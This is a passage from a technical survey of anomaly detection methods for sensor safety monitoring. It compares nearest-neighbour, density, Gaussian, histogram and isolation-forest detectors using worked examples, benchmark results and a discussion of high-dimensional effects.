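Distance alone ranks all five readings of the loose mode above 9, so any threshold low enough to flag 9 would also flag the whole loose mode. LOF ranks 9 first and gives every other reading a score of 1.25 or less. Breunig and colleagues give a similar example with clusters of 400 and 100 points, and show that no setting of an earlier distance-based definition can flag the outlier beside the dense cluster without also flagging points in the sparse one. They also prove that points deep inside an even cluster have a LOF close to 1, whatever the cluster's density.

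LOF still depends on k. Breunig and colleagues recommend at least 10, because smaller values can produce scores well above 1 even when the data are evenly spread. In one of their data sets, with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, the group of 10 stands out when k is between 10 and 35, but the group of 35 starts to look anomalous only at k = 45. They suggest computing LOF over a range of k and keeping the maximum.

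Goldstein and Uchida found that LOF raises many false alarms when local anomalies are of no interest. In the example, a reading of 9 may be a harmless departure from a very steady mode. They also describe two variants that address other weaknesses. LOF in effect assumes that neighbours lie evenly in all directions, so it can miss a point beside a narrow line of data, such as the line formed by two strongly correlated sensor channels. The connectivity-based outlier factor (COF) instead measures distance along a chain of points. LOF also scores points at the border of a sparse cluster too high when a dense cluster almost touches it. Influenced outlierness (INFLO) corrects this by also counting the points that have the scored point among their own neighbours.

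### Estimating density directly

Kernel density estimation places a small bump, usually a bell curve, on every training point and adds the bumps up. With one feature the estimate is

p̂(x) = (1/(n h)) Σ φ((x − xᵢ)/h),

where φ is the standard bell curve, n is the number of training points and h, the bandwidth, is the width of the bumps. The outlier score is usually −log p̂(x), which rises as the density falls.

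For the seven readings, a bandwidth of 1 gives a density of 0.058 at the lone 5 and 0.099 at 0, so 5 is the more anomalous. A bandwidth of 3 gives 0.067 at 5 and 0.058 at 0, which reverses the order because the wider bumps from both outer groups now add to the density at 5. If the bandwidth is much too small, the estimate becomes a row of separate spikes, and new normal inputs that fall between them look anomalous.

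The distance to the k-th neighbour also gives an estimate of density. If k of n training points lie within a distance r_k of the input, the density there is roughly their share of the data divided by the volume that holds them:

p̂(x) = k / (n V r_k^d),

where d is the number of features and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is 2 on a line. With k = 2 and the six other readings as training data, this gives 2/(6 × 2 × 3), or 0.056, at 5 and 0.083 at 0. For a fixed k and n, a larger distance always means a lower density, so both scores rank inputs in the same order. A kernel estimate fixes the width of the window and counts the points in it, whereas a kNN estimate fixes the count and measures the width. *Detecting Relative Anomaly* (2016) derives a similar link for the average distance, which falls roughly in a straight line as the sum of kernel similarities to the k neighbours rises.

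### Fitting a Gaussian

A much simpler density model fits a single bell-shaped cloud, a multivariate Gaussian, to all the training data. It needs only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the mean in units of that variation:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

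The logarithm of the Gaussian density is a constant minus D²/2, so the distance and the density rank inputs identically.

Mahalanobis distance can detect the warm idle engine. Suppose load and temperature have a correlation of 0.9 in normal operation. An engine two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, because high temperature is expected at high load. An engine with load one standard deviation below average and temperature one above has a distance of 4.5, although it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance.

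A single Gaussian fits poorly when normal data form several groups. The mean of the seven readings is exactly 5, so the lone reading in the gap has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible score. A reading from a valve stuck halfway between open and shut would therefore look the most normal. An engineer could fit a separate Gaussian to each operating mode if the modes are known or a clustering algorithm can find them.

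### One feature at a time

Histogram and tail methods do not use distances. The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) builds a histogram of each feature, finds the height of the bin the input falls in, and multiplies the inverses of these heights. In one comparison that Goldstein and Uchida cite, HBOS processed a data set in under a minute, while nearest-neighbour methods took over 23 hours.

HBOS is fast because it treats the features as independent, but this means it can miss unusual combinations of normal values. For example, an engine might be idle and cool half the time, and loaded and hot the other half. With two bins per feature, each of height 0.5, HBOS gives every combination the score 1/0.5 × 1/0.5 = 4, including an idle engine that is hot. In *ADBench*, a benchmark for anomaly detectors, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) use the term "dependency anomalies" for inputs that break the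 normal relation between features.

ECOD (empirical-cumulative-distribution-based outlier detection) scores an input by how far into the tail of each feature's distribution it lies. For each feature, it finds the share of training values at or below the input's value and the share at or above it. It then sums the negative logarithms of these shares over the features three times, once for the lower tails, once for the upper tails, and once with each feature's tail chosen by the direction of its skew. The largest sum is the score. COPOD (copula-based outlier detection) starts from a copula, a function that describes how features depend on one another after each value is replaced by its rank. Its final score also adds up tail logarithms feature by feature, so it misses much the same outliers as ECOD.

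ECOD and COPOD don't require choosing a k or a bandwidth, but they can only find extreme values. Of the seven readings, four are at or below 5 and four are at or above it, so both tail shares are 4/7 and the reading 5 gets the lowest score. ECOD and COPOD therefore miss the stuck valve, but HBOS can detect it if its bins are narrow enough to leave the gap empty.

### Three hard cases

In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) built three small two-dimensional data sets on which common detectors fail in different ways.

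In the first, normal points form a ring and the anomalies lie at its centre. Nearest-neighbour scores and LOF detect them easily because the middle of the ring is empty. An isolation forest has difficulty detecting them, as it did with the lone 5. A single Gaussian would do even worse, because its mean is at the centre of the ring. A machine that cycles steadily can produce such a ring in a plot of, say, position against speed. A stall halfway through the stroke would fall inside the ring.

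The next data set has anomalies just outside a tight group of normal points, like the reading of 9 above. LOF finds them, but nearest-neighbour scores and isolation forests don't.

In the last example, a cluster of anomalies lies some distance from the normal data. LOF misclassifies some of them as normal because it compares them largely with one another, while the other methods detect them. This case is the most worrying for safety because a fault that persists or recurs will often produce a cluster. The examples show that replacing one detector with another can fix one kind of miss but introduce another. They were chosen to be difficult and do not show how often each shape occurs in practice.

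### When the hazard is already in the training data

Repeated anomalies can make a hazard look normal. If a logging error stores the same faulty record six times, each copy has five others at distance zero, so its k-th-neighbour score is zero for any k up to 5. A sensor that sticks at one value can produce thousands of copies. Duplicates cause a further problem for LOF, because a point with at least k exact copies has infinite density. Breunig and colleagues note this problem and suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

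Gu and colleagues work out when a nearest-neighbour score can separate anomalies from normal data. They assume that the two occupy separate regions with a gap between them. If k/n is larger than the contamination rate η, an anomaly has too few other anomalies to fill its k nearest neighbours. Its k-th neighbour must then lie across the gap, so its score is at least the width of the gap. Normal points in a crowded region have their k neighbours nearby and score low. With a wide enough gap, only normal points near the edge of the normal region can outrank an anomaly. If k/n is below η, this guarantee no longer holds, and a group of identical anomalies can score zero.

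Of the 525,600 readings from the pump with the failing bearing, the normal ones lie between 0 and 1 and the faulty 3% between 2.00 and 2.01. The table compares a reading in the middle of the faulty cluster with normal readings, at a fine and a coarse setting of each method. In the last two rows, a higher number means a more normal reading.

| Method | Fine setting | Coarse setting |
|---|---|---|
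| k-th-neighbour distance | k = 20: fault 0.000006, normal 0.00002 | k = 20,000: fault 1.01, normal at most 0.04 |
| LOF | k = 20: both about 1 | k = 20,000: fault about 8, normal about 1 |
| Kernel density | h = 0.001: fault 3.0, normal 0.97 | h = 0.1: fault 0.12, normal at least 0.49 |
| HBOS (share of data in the bin) | 100 bins: fault 0.03, normal 0.02 | 10 bins: fault 0.03, normal 0.19 |

With k = 20, which the usual advice would suggest, readings from the failing bearing look more normal than those from normal operation. With k = 20,000, which is 3.8% of the data and just above the contamination rate, the fault stands out clearly. But a legitimate operating mode would also score high if its readings were far from the others and the pump spent less than about two weeks a year in it. Coarse settings can also hide small gaps, as happened in the seven-reading example with k = 3 and a bandwidth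 of 3.

An engineer can use a smaller k by storing fewer readings, because the ratio of k to n is what matters. A random sample of 1,000 readings from the year would contain about 30 faulty ones, so a k of 50 would be enough. Subsampling has the same effect in an isolation forest.

A Gaussian has no such setting. It gives the faulty reading a Mahalanobis distance of 5.2 when fitted to normal readings only, but 3.8 when fitted to the whole year, because the faults shift the mean towards themselves and inflate the variance. A threshold of 4 would catch the fault only in the first case. Goldstein and Uchida describe robust ways to estimate the covariance. One fits the Gaussian, removes the most distant points and fits it again. Another, the minimum covariance determinant, fits the Gaussian to the most compact subset of the data it can find. Both help only if the anomalies are a minority and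 lie far from the rest.

Contamination limits how high the fault can score with ECOD and COPOD. About 3% of the year's readings are at or above 2.00, so a faulty reading there has an upper-tail share of 0.03. Normal readings in the lowest 3% of the year score higher, so a threshold low enough to catch every faulty reading would also raise false alarms on all those normal readings.

### What a deployment has to supply

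Distances depend on units. If pressure varies by 2,000 pascals and temperature by 20 °C, temperature barely affects a nearest-neighbour score. In kilopascals, the same pressure varies by only 2, and temperature dominates. Engineers usually rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, or to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Kernel density estimates and LOF also need rescaling, whereas the Mahalanobis distance, HBOS, ECOD and standard isolation forests give the same ranking in any units.

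Rescaling can introduce errors of its own. Goldstein and Uchida warn about mixing an on/off feature with a measured length when both run from 0 to 1. Two inputs always differ by 0 or 1 in the on/off feature but usually by much less than 1 in length, so the on/off feature outweighs the length. Contaminated training data can also distort the scaling. If temperatures normally range from 20 to 90 °C, a single faulty reading of 400 °C extends the range to 400 °C and shrinks every ordinary temperature difference to less than a fifth of the rescaled value it would otherwise have.

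Nearest-neighbour scores, LOF and kernel density estimates also need the training data while the system runs. A year of minute-by-minute readings from 100 channels takes about 210 megabytes at four bytes per value. A Gaussian for the same channels needs only 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. The advantage of storing the data is that engineers who later discover the failing bearing can delete its readings, which changes the k-th-neighbour score at once without retraining.

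A plain search compares each new input with every stored point, which for that year of data means computing 525,600 distances over 100 channels. The isolation forest with default settings needs at most 800 comparisons. An index can make the search faster. *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) uses a k-d tree, which divides the stored points into nested boxes so that the search can skip distant ones. The tree takes extra time to build, and it speeds up the search only on average. In the worst case the search still visits every point, and the designers of a runtime monitor have to plan for that.

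Approximate search examines only the most promising part of the stored data and may overlook a true neighbour. It still returns k real training points, so the k-th-neighbour distance it reports can be too large but never too small. If the threshold was set using exact distances, approximate search can therefore add false alarms but no misses. With LOF it can also add misses, because LOF divides one density by another, and errors in the neighbours' densities can lower the score as well as raise it.

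## Which method finds the most outliers on labelled test data?

No method ranks first on every data set. The ranking depends heavily on the kind of anomaly in the test data and on whether the researchers removed anomalies from the training data.

### The design of ADBench

Most recent comparisons follow ADBench, a benchmark in which Han and colleagues ran 30 algorithms on 57 data sets, for a total of 98,436 experiments. Fourteen of the algorithms are unsupervised, and the other 16 learn from labelled anomalies. Forty-seven of the data sets come from earlier collections in medicine, finance and other fields. For the other ten, the researchers passed images and texts through pretrained neural networks and used the networks' internal values as features. They treated one class as normal and kept enough examples from the other classes for anomalies to make up 5% of the data.

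Each algorithm was trained on 70% of a data set and scored the remaining 30%. Both parts contained the same share of anomalies, so the training data included anomalies too. Every algorithm used its default settings.

None of the unsupervised algorithms was statistically better than all the others. CBLOF did best on average. It groups the data into clusters and gives high scores to points that are in small clusters or far from large ones. Two detectors based on neural networks, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did worse than simpler methods. Han and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' many settings, which are hard to tune without labels.

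Labelling a few anomalies helped more than choosing a better unsupervised detector. Semi-supervised methods combine some labelled anomalies with unlabelled data. With just 1% of the training anomalies labelled, these methods had a median AUROC of 0.756, and most of them beat CBLOF. Ordinary classifiers reached only 0.608 with the same labels, and most needed about 10% of the anomalies labelled to beat CBLOF. A plant with even a few confirmed faults on record should therefore use them as labels, although they will rarely cover every kind of fault.

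### Which detector suits which anomaly?

Public data usually mixes several kinds of anomaly, so Han and colleagues also made synthetic data sets. They discarded the original anomalies, fitted a statistical model to the normal data, and generated new normal points and four types of anomaly.

| Type | How the researchers made it | Best unsupervised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same centres as the normal clusters, with the covariance multiplied by 5 | LOF |
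| Global | Spread evenly between 1.1 times the lowest and 1.1 times the highest normal value of each feature | kNN |
| Dependency | Ordinary values of each feature, combined independently of one another | kNN, followed by LOF |
| Clustered | Clusters with their means multiplied by 5 | One-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the data |

The warm idle engine is a dependency anomaly, and the failing bearing is a clustered anomaly. LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies, as expected from the bearing example.

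For local, global and dependency anomalies, the best unsupervised detector also beat most of the methods that used labels. Local anomalies differ so much from one another that a few examples are not representative of the rest. Labels helped with clustered anomalies, where a few examples represent the whole cluster. Knowing what form a fault will take can therefore be more useful than having some examples of it.

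Szalai and Horváth found even larger differences on their own synthetic data. When the anomalies formed one tight cluster, isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.956 and ECOD 0.983, but LOF had 0.365 and kNN 0.002, which means kNN ranked the anomalies almost entirely below the normal points. In another data set, the anomalies formed a ring around a dense cloud of normal points, with a sparser cloud elsewhere. On this data set, LOF had an AUROC of 1.000, isolation forest 0.961, kNN 0.846 and ECOD 0.656.

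Szalai and Horváth designed these tests to show the strengths of their own method, RIFT. Even so, isolation forest was the only one of these four older methods to do well on both tests. That makes it a reasonable choice when engineers cannot predict the type of fault, although it is weak at detecting outliers between two groups.

### Clean training data change the order

Han and colleagues tested the effect of contamination by copying the anomalies in both the training and test data. With six copies of each anomaly, the median AUROC of the unsupervised methods fell by about 16%, while that of the methods using labels barely changed.

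Szalai and Horváth compared methods on the ADBench data, leaving the anomalies in. On data sets with at most 20,000 points and 500 features, isolation forest had the highest mean AUROC, 0.756. The two main versions of RIFT had 0.753 and 0.752, kNN had 0.748, and LOF came last of 13 methods with 0.648. Isolation forest's lead over RIFT is negligible. On the full collection, RIFT was ahead by 0.7634 to 0.7632, and isolation forest's results vary by about 2% between random seeds.

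Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025), in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*, trained 20 methods on clean data instead. Across 121 data sets, kNN and LOF both had a mean AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for isolation forest. kNN had the best average rank, followed by LOF. Their method, DEAN, trains 100 small neural networks to output 1 for normal data and scores an input by how far the outputs deviate from 1. It had a mean AUROC of 0.78. DEAN ranked first on the larger half of the data sets, but it took about 15 minutes per data set on a single processor core.

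The means are not directly comparable because they come from different collections of data sets. Only 57 of the 121 data sets are unrelated to one another. The rest include ten versions each of the SVHN and CIFAR-10 image collections, so images weigh heavily in the average. Comparing results on the same data set is fairer. In the table, "mixed" means the anomalies stayed in the data, and "clean" means the researchers removed them from the training set.

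| Data set | LOF, mixed | LOF, clean | kNN, mixed | kNN, clean | Isolation forest, mixed | Isolation forest, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| optdigits | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| pendigits | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| breastw | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, kNN was worse than chance on mixed data and nearly perfect with clean training data. Other differences in set-up may have contributed, but we would expect the same change from the pump example. Isolation forest gains less from clean training data, probably because its small subsamples already contain few anomalies.

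Engineers who can trust their records of normal operation should therefore try kNN first. If the records may contain undetected faults, isolation forest or CBLOF is a safer starting point.

### Detectors pretrained on other tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. The user supplies a new table as context, and the model makes predictions without further training. FoMo-0D and OutFormer are pretrained specifically for outlier detection. TabPFN is a general model for tables that also has an unsupervised mode.

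Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, compared these models with older detectors on 14 tables of data. They used a small class as the anomalies and left it out of the training data. All test rows came from "entities" absent from the training data, such as new people or later time periods. The results table includes their own method, CCD. In it, "False alarms" is FPR95, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision over the possible detection rates.

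| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPR | False alarms | AUROC on worst table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.742 | 0.432 | 59% | 0.485 |
| Isolation forest | 0.705 | 0.397 | 65% | 0.414 |
| LOF | 0.665 | 0.384 | 70% | 0.313 |
| FoMo-0D | 0.676 | 0.431 | 72% | 0.254 |
| OutFormer | 0.682 | 0.404 | 72% | 0.464 |
| TabPFN, unsupervised | 0.749 | 0.481 | 55% | 0.341 |
| CCD | 0.818 | 0.524 | 50% | 0.488 |

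On this evidence, pretrained detectors are not a clear improvement on the simple methods. FoMo-0D and OutFormer have a lower mean AUROC than kNN and isolation forest, and they raise more false alarms. TabPFN is slightly ahead of kNN on average but much worse on its worst table. CCD does best overall, but it also uses the class of each training row and the entity the row came from, which many sensor records lack. Even CCD raises an alarm on half of the normal rows when it catches 95% of the anomalies. These results come from a single comparison, run by the developers of a competing method.

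Wu and colleagues also show that the usual random split overstates how well detectors perform, because it puts rows from the same person or machine in both the training and test sets. With random splits, LOF has a higher mean AUROC than isolation forest (0.740 against 0.713), but isolation forest does better on new entities, meaning people or machines absent from the training data. In a separate check, 13 of 14 detectors gave normal rows from new entities higher outlier scores than normal rows from familiar ones. A detector trained and tested on readings from the same ten pumps may therefore raise many more false alarms on an eleventh.

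### How the choice of test decides the winner

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) studied the design of the tests themselves. They derived thousands of benchmarks from 19 public data sets, varying how closely anomalies resemble normal points, how much anomalies differ from one another, how common they are and how many features are irrelevant. They warn that researchers who use only a few data sets risk developing algorithms that work only on those.

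Irrelevant features make normal points look unusual, because each one is another chance for a normal point to have an extreme value. When Han and colleagues added noise features until they made up half of the input, unsupervised methods lost up to 10% of their AUROC, while supervised methods lost at most 5%. Labels help a supervised method ignore the noise. Emmott and colleagues point out that users of an unsupervised detector can define what they are looking for only by choosing the features.

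The ranking also depends on the metric. In Wu and colleagues' results, isolation forest beats FoMo-0D on AUROC but loses to it on AUPR, which depends more on the inputs with the highest scores. Isolation forest also has fewer false alarms at 95% detection.

A method's settings can affect the result more than the choice of method does. On the mammography data, reducing the number of points per tree from 256 to four raised RIFT's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.914. On the satellite data, the same change lowered it from 0.677 to 0.611. Both differences are larger than the gap between the mean scores of isolation forest and ECOD on the smaller data sets.

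### What a safety engineer can learn from these results

Many benchmark "anomalies" are members of a small class. Emmott and colleagues wanted anomalies that come from a different process than the normal data, so they relabelled data sets built for classification. In data sets with two classes, they labelled the smaller class as anomalous. If most records in a clinic's data came from ill patients, this rule would label the healthy people as anomalies. A good score on such data therefore shows that a detector can separate two groups, but not that it can find the dangerous group.

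Anomalies are also far more common in benchmarks than in many real systems. Emmott and colleagues report that anomalies make up between 1% and 10% of the data in most published experiments, and Han and colleagues accepted data sets with up to 40%. In many security applications, the estimated share is between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Both benchmarks leave out time series, so neither tests whether a detector would notice the flat pressure signal.

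Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the thresholds an engineer would use. Suppose detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.8. Detector A ranks 80% of the anomalies above every normal input and the other 20% below every normal input. Detector B ranks every anomaly above 80% of the normal inputs and below the remaining 20%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches 80% of the anomalies and B catches none.

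Averaging over data sets hides failures as well. These are some of the individual results behind the means that Szalai and Horváth report, with the anomalies left in the data:

| Data set | Isolation forest | kNN | LOF | ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vertebral | 0.355 | 0.381 | 0.457 | 0.420 |
| yeast | 0.397 | 0.401 | 0.464 | 0.444 |
| Wilt | 0.462 | 0.689 | 0.665 | 0.394 |
| vowels | 0.755 | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.593 |
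| Mean over the smaller data sets | 0.756 | 0.748 | 0.648 | 0.721 |

Isolation forest had the best mean but did worse than chance on at least six data sets. On vertebral, a set of spine measurements, flagging low scores would have worked better than flagging high ones, but nobody could know that without labels.

Methods trained on clean data can still score poorly on some data sets. In the tests by Klüttermann and colleagues, HBOS, ECOD and COPOD scored between 0.34 and 0.45 on the vertebral, yeast and Wilt data sets. DEAN, despite its mean of 0.78, scored 0.50 on the cover data set, where kNN and LOF both scored 1.00.

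Engineers can use published comparisons to choose a few candidate methods, but they need to test those methods on their own system. They could generate the four types of anomaly from their own normal records, as Han and colleagues did, and add any real faults they have. They should keep all data from some machines out of training and measure the miss rate for each type of fault at a false-alarm rate the operators can tolerate, because the highest of these miss rates matters more for safety than the average.

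## What happens to these scores on high-dimensional sensor data?

Most of the worked examples so far used one or two features. A large machine may have hundreds or thousands of sensor channels, and each one adds a dimension to the data. If a fault affects only one channel, the ordinary variation in the healthy channels adds up in the outlier score and can hide the fault.

### One faulty channel among many

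Suppose that d channels vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One sensor then develops an offset of +5. A healthy channel deviates by that much in fewer than one in a million readings, so the fault is obvious from that channel alone.

The squared distance from the mean is the sum of the squared readings. For normal inputs from d channels, it averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The fault's offset adds about 25 to this sum. With 10 channels, the standard deviation is 4.5, so the fault adds 5.6 standard deviations. With 1,000 channels, the standard deviation is 44.7, so the same fault adds only 0.56 standard deviations.

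The table shows how many such faults each of two detectors catches when 1% of normal inputs raise an alarm. One uses the squared distance, and the other uses the largest deviation on any single channel.

| Channels | Standard deviations added by the fault | Caught by squared distance | Caught by largest single deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 86% | 96% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 26% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 4% | 72% |
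| 10,000 | 0.18 | 2% | 55% |

The Mahalanobis distance gives the same results as the ordinary distance here because the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable. Nearest-neighbour scores have the same weakness. The squared distance from an input to a random training point is, on average, d plus the input's squared distance from the mean. The fault therefore adds about 25 to this squared distance too, and variation in the healthy channels masks it.

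An isolation forest fails for a different reason, which is that few or none of its cuts use the faulty channel. With the usual settings, an input meets at most 8 cuts in each of 100 trees, or 800 in all. Each cut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the faulty channel, so the expected number that do is at most 0.8. With 800 cuts, the chance that none uses it is about 45%, and the fault then has no effect on the score. Any cut that does use it falls within the range of the training data, so it sends the faulty reading down the same branch as the highest healthy one.

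In *CFOF*, Angiulli (2019) measured how isolation forest scores change as dimensions are added to normally distributed data. The standard deviation of the scores, divided by their mean, fell from 0.103 with one dimension to 0.018 with 10,000. In a similar test on evenly spread data with 10,000 dimensions, the scores hardly depended on a point's distance from the mean.

### When distances become alike

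As the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and farthest points tend to become almost equally distant, an effect called distance concentration. With 1,000 independent channels, two normal inputs are about 44.7 apart on average, and 95% of pairs are between 42.7 and 46.7 apart.

Concentration depends on the relative variance of the distances. For squared distances from the mean, this is

RV = Var(‖x‖²) / (E‖x‖²)².

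In the example, the relative variance is 2d/d², or 2/d, which shrinks towards zero as channels are added. Earlier work had shown that distances concentrate whenever the relative variance shrinks to zero. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse, that for large enough samples the distances stay spread out if the relative variance does not shrink to zero.

More training data help only a little. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) found that in high dimensions the contrast between near and far points grows very slowly with the size of the data set. Peng, Gui and Wu (2024) prove in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* that, when features are independent, Minkowski distances (which include ordinary Euclidean distance), cosine distance and Chebyshev distance (the largest difference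 on any single feature) all concentrate.

But the detector in the last column of the table also uses the largest single deviation, and it does best. In 1,000 healthy channels, the largest deviation is between 3 and 4 about 87% of the time. This narrow range makes a deviation of 5 easier to recognise. A score can therefore concentrate and still separate a fault from normal data.

### Irrelevant channels

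Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, argue that irrelevant features are a bigger problem than the concentration of distances. In one of their simulations, an outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every dimension became easier to detect as dimensions were added. Each dimension raises the outlier's squared distance from the mean by 3 more than expected for a normal point, so the excess is 6.7 standard deviations with 10 dimensions and 67 with 1,000.

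They then fixed the number of dimensions at 100 and made the outlier unusual in only some of them. The other dimensions could mask the outlier. In the 1,000-channel example, a deviation of 2 would have to appear on about 45 channels to raise the squared distance by three standard deviations.

Some important anomalies affect only a small part of the data. *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (Choi and Marron, 2019) shows measurements along one gene in cancer samples. Two samples are outliers because their cells processed part of the gene abnormally, but the rest of their curves have much the same structure as those of the other samples.

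Engineers cannot delete the irrelevant channels in advance, because a channel's relevance depends on the fault. Cabin pressure is little help in detecting an oil leak but may be the only sign of a failing door seal.

Zimek and colleagues also point out that a detector can rank inputs well even when its scores are nearly equal. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) found that neighbour relations can remain correct when noise dominates the distances. A narrow range of scores is therefore not enough reason to reject a detector. In the 1,000-channel example, however, the ranking is poor, because the squared distance has an AUROC of only about 0.65.

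### Hubs

Hubness is the tendency of a few points, called hubs, to appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. It arises because points near the mean are closer to everything else. In the 1,000-channel example, two training points with squared distances of 900 and 1,100 from the mean have average squared distances of 1,900 and 2,100 to other points, so the first appears in many more neighbour lists.

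*How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (Powell, 2022) found that hubness and concentration were strongest in data from a single Gaussian, weaker in evenly spread data and weakest in data with many clusters. These effects may therefore be weaker in sensor data with several operating modes than the example suggests.

Hubs are a particular problem for detectors that count how often a point appears in other points' neighbour lists. Such detectors flag points with low counts, but in high dimensions most normal points have low counts too. In Angiulli's simulations with 100 or more dimensions, the vast majority of points had scores close to the maximum. Hubs can also make contaminated training data more harmful, because a faulty record that is a hub can lower the nearest-neighbour scores of many later inputs.

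### The number of combinations

A detector could instead examine small groups of channels separately, but a thousand channels form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023) lists this exponential search among the recognised problems of high-dimensional data.

False alarms increase with the number of checks. If engineers set an alarm at three standard deviations on each of 1,000 independent channels, about 93% of normal inputs will trigger at least one. If they check every pair of channels and each check has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a normal input will trigger about 50 alarms on average. Stricter limits reduce false alarms but miss smaller faults.

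### Does correlation between sensors help?

The usual reply is that real sensors are correlated. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the smallest number of variables needed to describe it. If load, speed and outside temperature determine all of a machine's readings, the intrinsic dimension is three, however many sensors the machine has. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (Ting, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) mentions low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers work reasonably well on data with many features.

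Durrant and Kabán studied models in which hidden factors drive the channels. With one factor y, such as load, channel i reads

xᵢ = aᵢ y + δᵢ,

where aᵢ is the channel's sensitivity to the factor and δᵢ is its own noise. Suppose every sensitivity is 1 and both the load and the noise have a variance of 1. The relative variance then approaches 0.5 as channels are added, so the distances do not concentrate.

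Channels that contain only noise can bring concentration back. If 100 channels follow the load and 900 record only noise, the relative variance is about 0.02. With 9,900 noise channels, it falls to about 0.0004. Durrant and Kabán conclude that, to prevent concentration, the number of channels carrying a shared factor must grow in proportion to the total. They also show that having many hidden factors does not cause concentration as long as the channels remain richly correlated, so intrinsic dimension is only a rough guide to whether concentration will occur.

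Even when correlation prevents concentration, it may not reveal the fault. Suppose each of 1,000 channels equals the load plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one sensor again reads 5 too high. The methods now give very different results:

- The squared distance from the mean varies by about 1,400 as the load changes, so an extra 25 is even harder to detect than before.
- A nearest-neighbour detector with enough training data compares the input with records at almost the same load. Their squared distances average about 20 and vary by about 1, so the fault stands out clearly.
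- The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the shared variation. The fault adds about 2,500 to its square, or 56 standard deviations.
- The isolation forest still makes fewer than one cut on the faulty channel, on average, along the input's paths.

A smaller offset of 0.5, still five times the channel's noise, adds only 0.25 to the squared nearest-neighbour distance, which is less than the normal variation. It adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, or 0.56 standard deviations, as in the first example. Correlation lets these methods account for changes in load, but the noise still has 1,000 independent parts, so correlation helps when a fault is large compared with the combined noise of all the channels.

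The Mahalanobis distance also needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which has 500,500 separate entries for 1,000 channels. With 1,000 or fewer training records, the usual estimate cannot be inverted, so the distance cannot be computed without some simplification. Choi and Marron note that the estimate can be poor even when there are more records than features.

### The most probable input can be an anomaly

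A fault can also make an input look too ordinary. Suppose a data logger loses its connection and fills every channel with that channel's long-term average. In the first example, with independent channels, this produces a vector of 1,000 zeros.

The all-zero vector has the highest density of any input, e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times that of a point at distance 31.6 from the mean. Yet nearly all normal inputs lie close to distance 31.6, and their distances have a standard deviation of only 0.7. Inputs almost never fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. Farther out, the volume grows while the density falls, and the two effects balance near √1,000, or 31.6.

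Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *FORTE*, distinguish the density of an input from the probability of drawing an input with that density. In low dimensions, inputs with high density are usually also the ones likely to be drawn, but in high dimensions they often are not. The region that contains nearly all the probability is called the typical set.

All three families of detector would miss the broken logger's all-zero vector. Its density-based outlier score is the lowest possible. Its nearest-neighbour score is also low, because it is about 31.6 from a typical training point, while two normal inputs are about 44.7 apart. It is near the middle of every channel's range, so an isolation forest gives it a long path.

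Engineers can catch this fault by also setting a lower limit on the squared distance. The all-zero vector has a squared distance of 0, which is 22 standard deviations below the average of 1,000. But a lower limit does not help with the single offset of 5, and faults with opposite effects can cancel out. If 25 other channels freeze at their averages, they remove about 25 from the squared distance, which is what the faulty sensor adds.

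### Generative models and unfamiliar images

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns to produce data like its training data. Some of these models also compute a density, or likelihood, for any input, so a system could try to detect unfamiliar images by rejecting those with a low likelihood.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihood scores can fail badly on images. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, than to CIFAR-10 itself. A detector that rejects low-likelihood images would therefore accept the unfamiliar images more readily than the familiar ones.

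More training would not necessarily help. Glow, one of the models, uses reversible steps to convert an image into a point in a simple distribution. It computes the image's likelihood from the density at that point and a factor for how much the steps stretch or compress the space. The researchers showed that if this factor is the same for all images, the problem with CIFAR-10 and SVHN remains whatever the network's parameters are. They suggest that the models learn simple pixel statistics rather than what an image shows.

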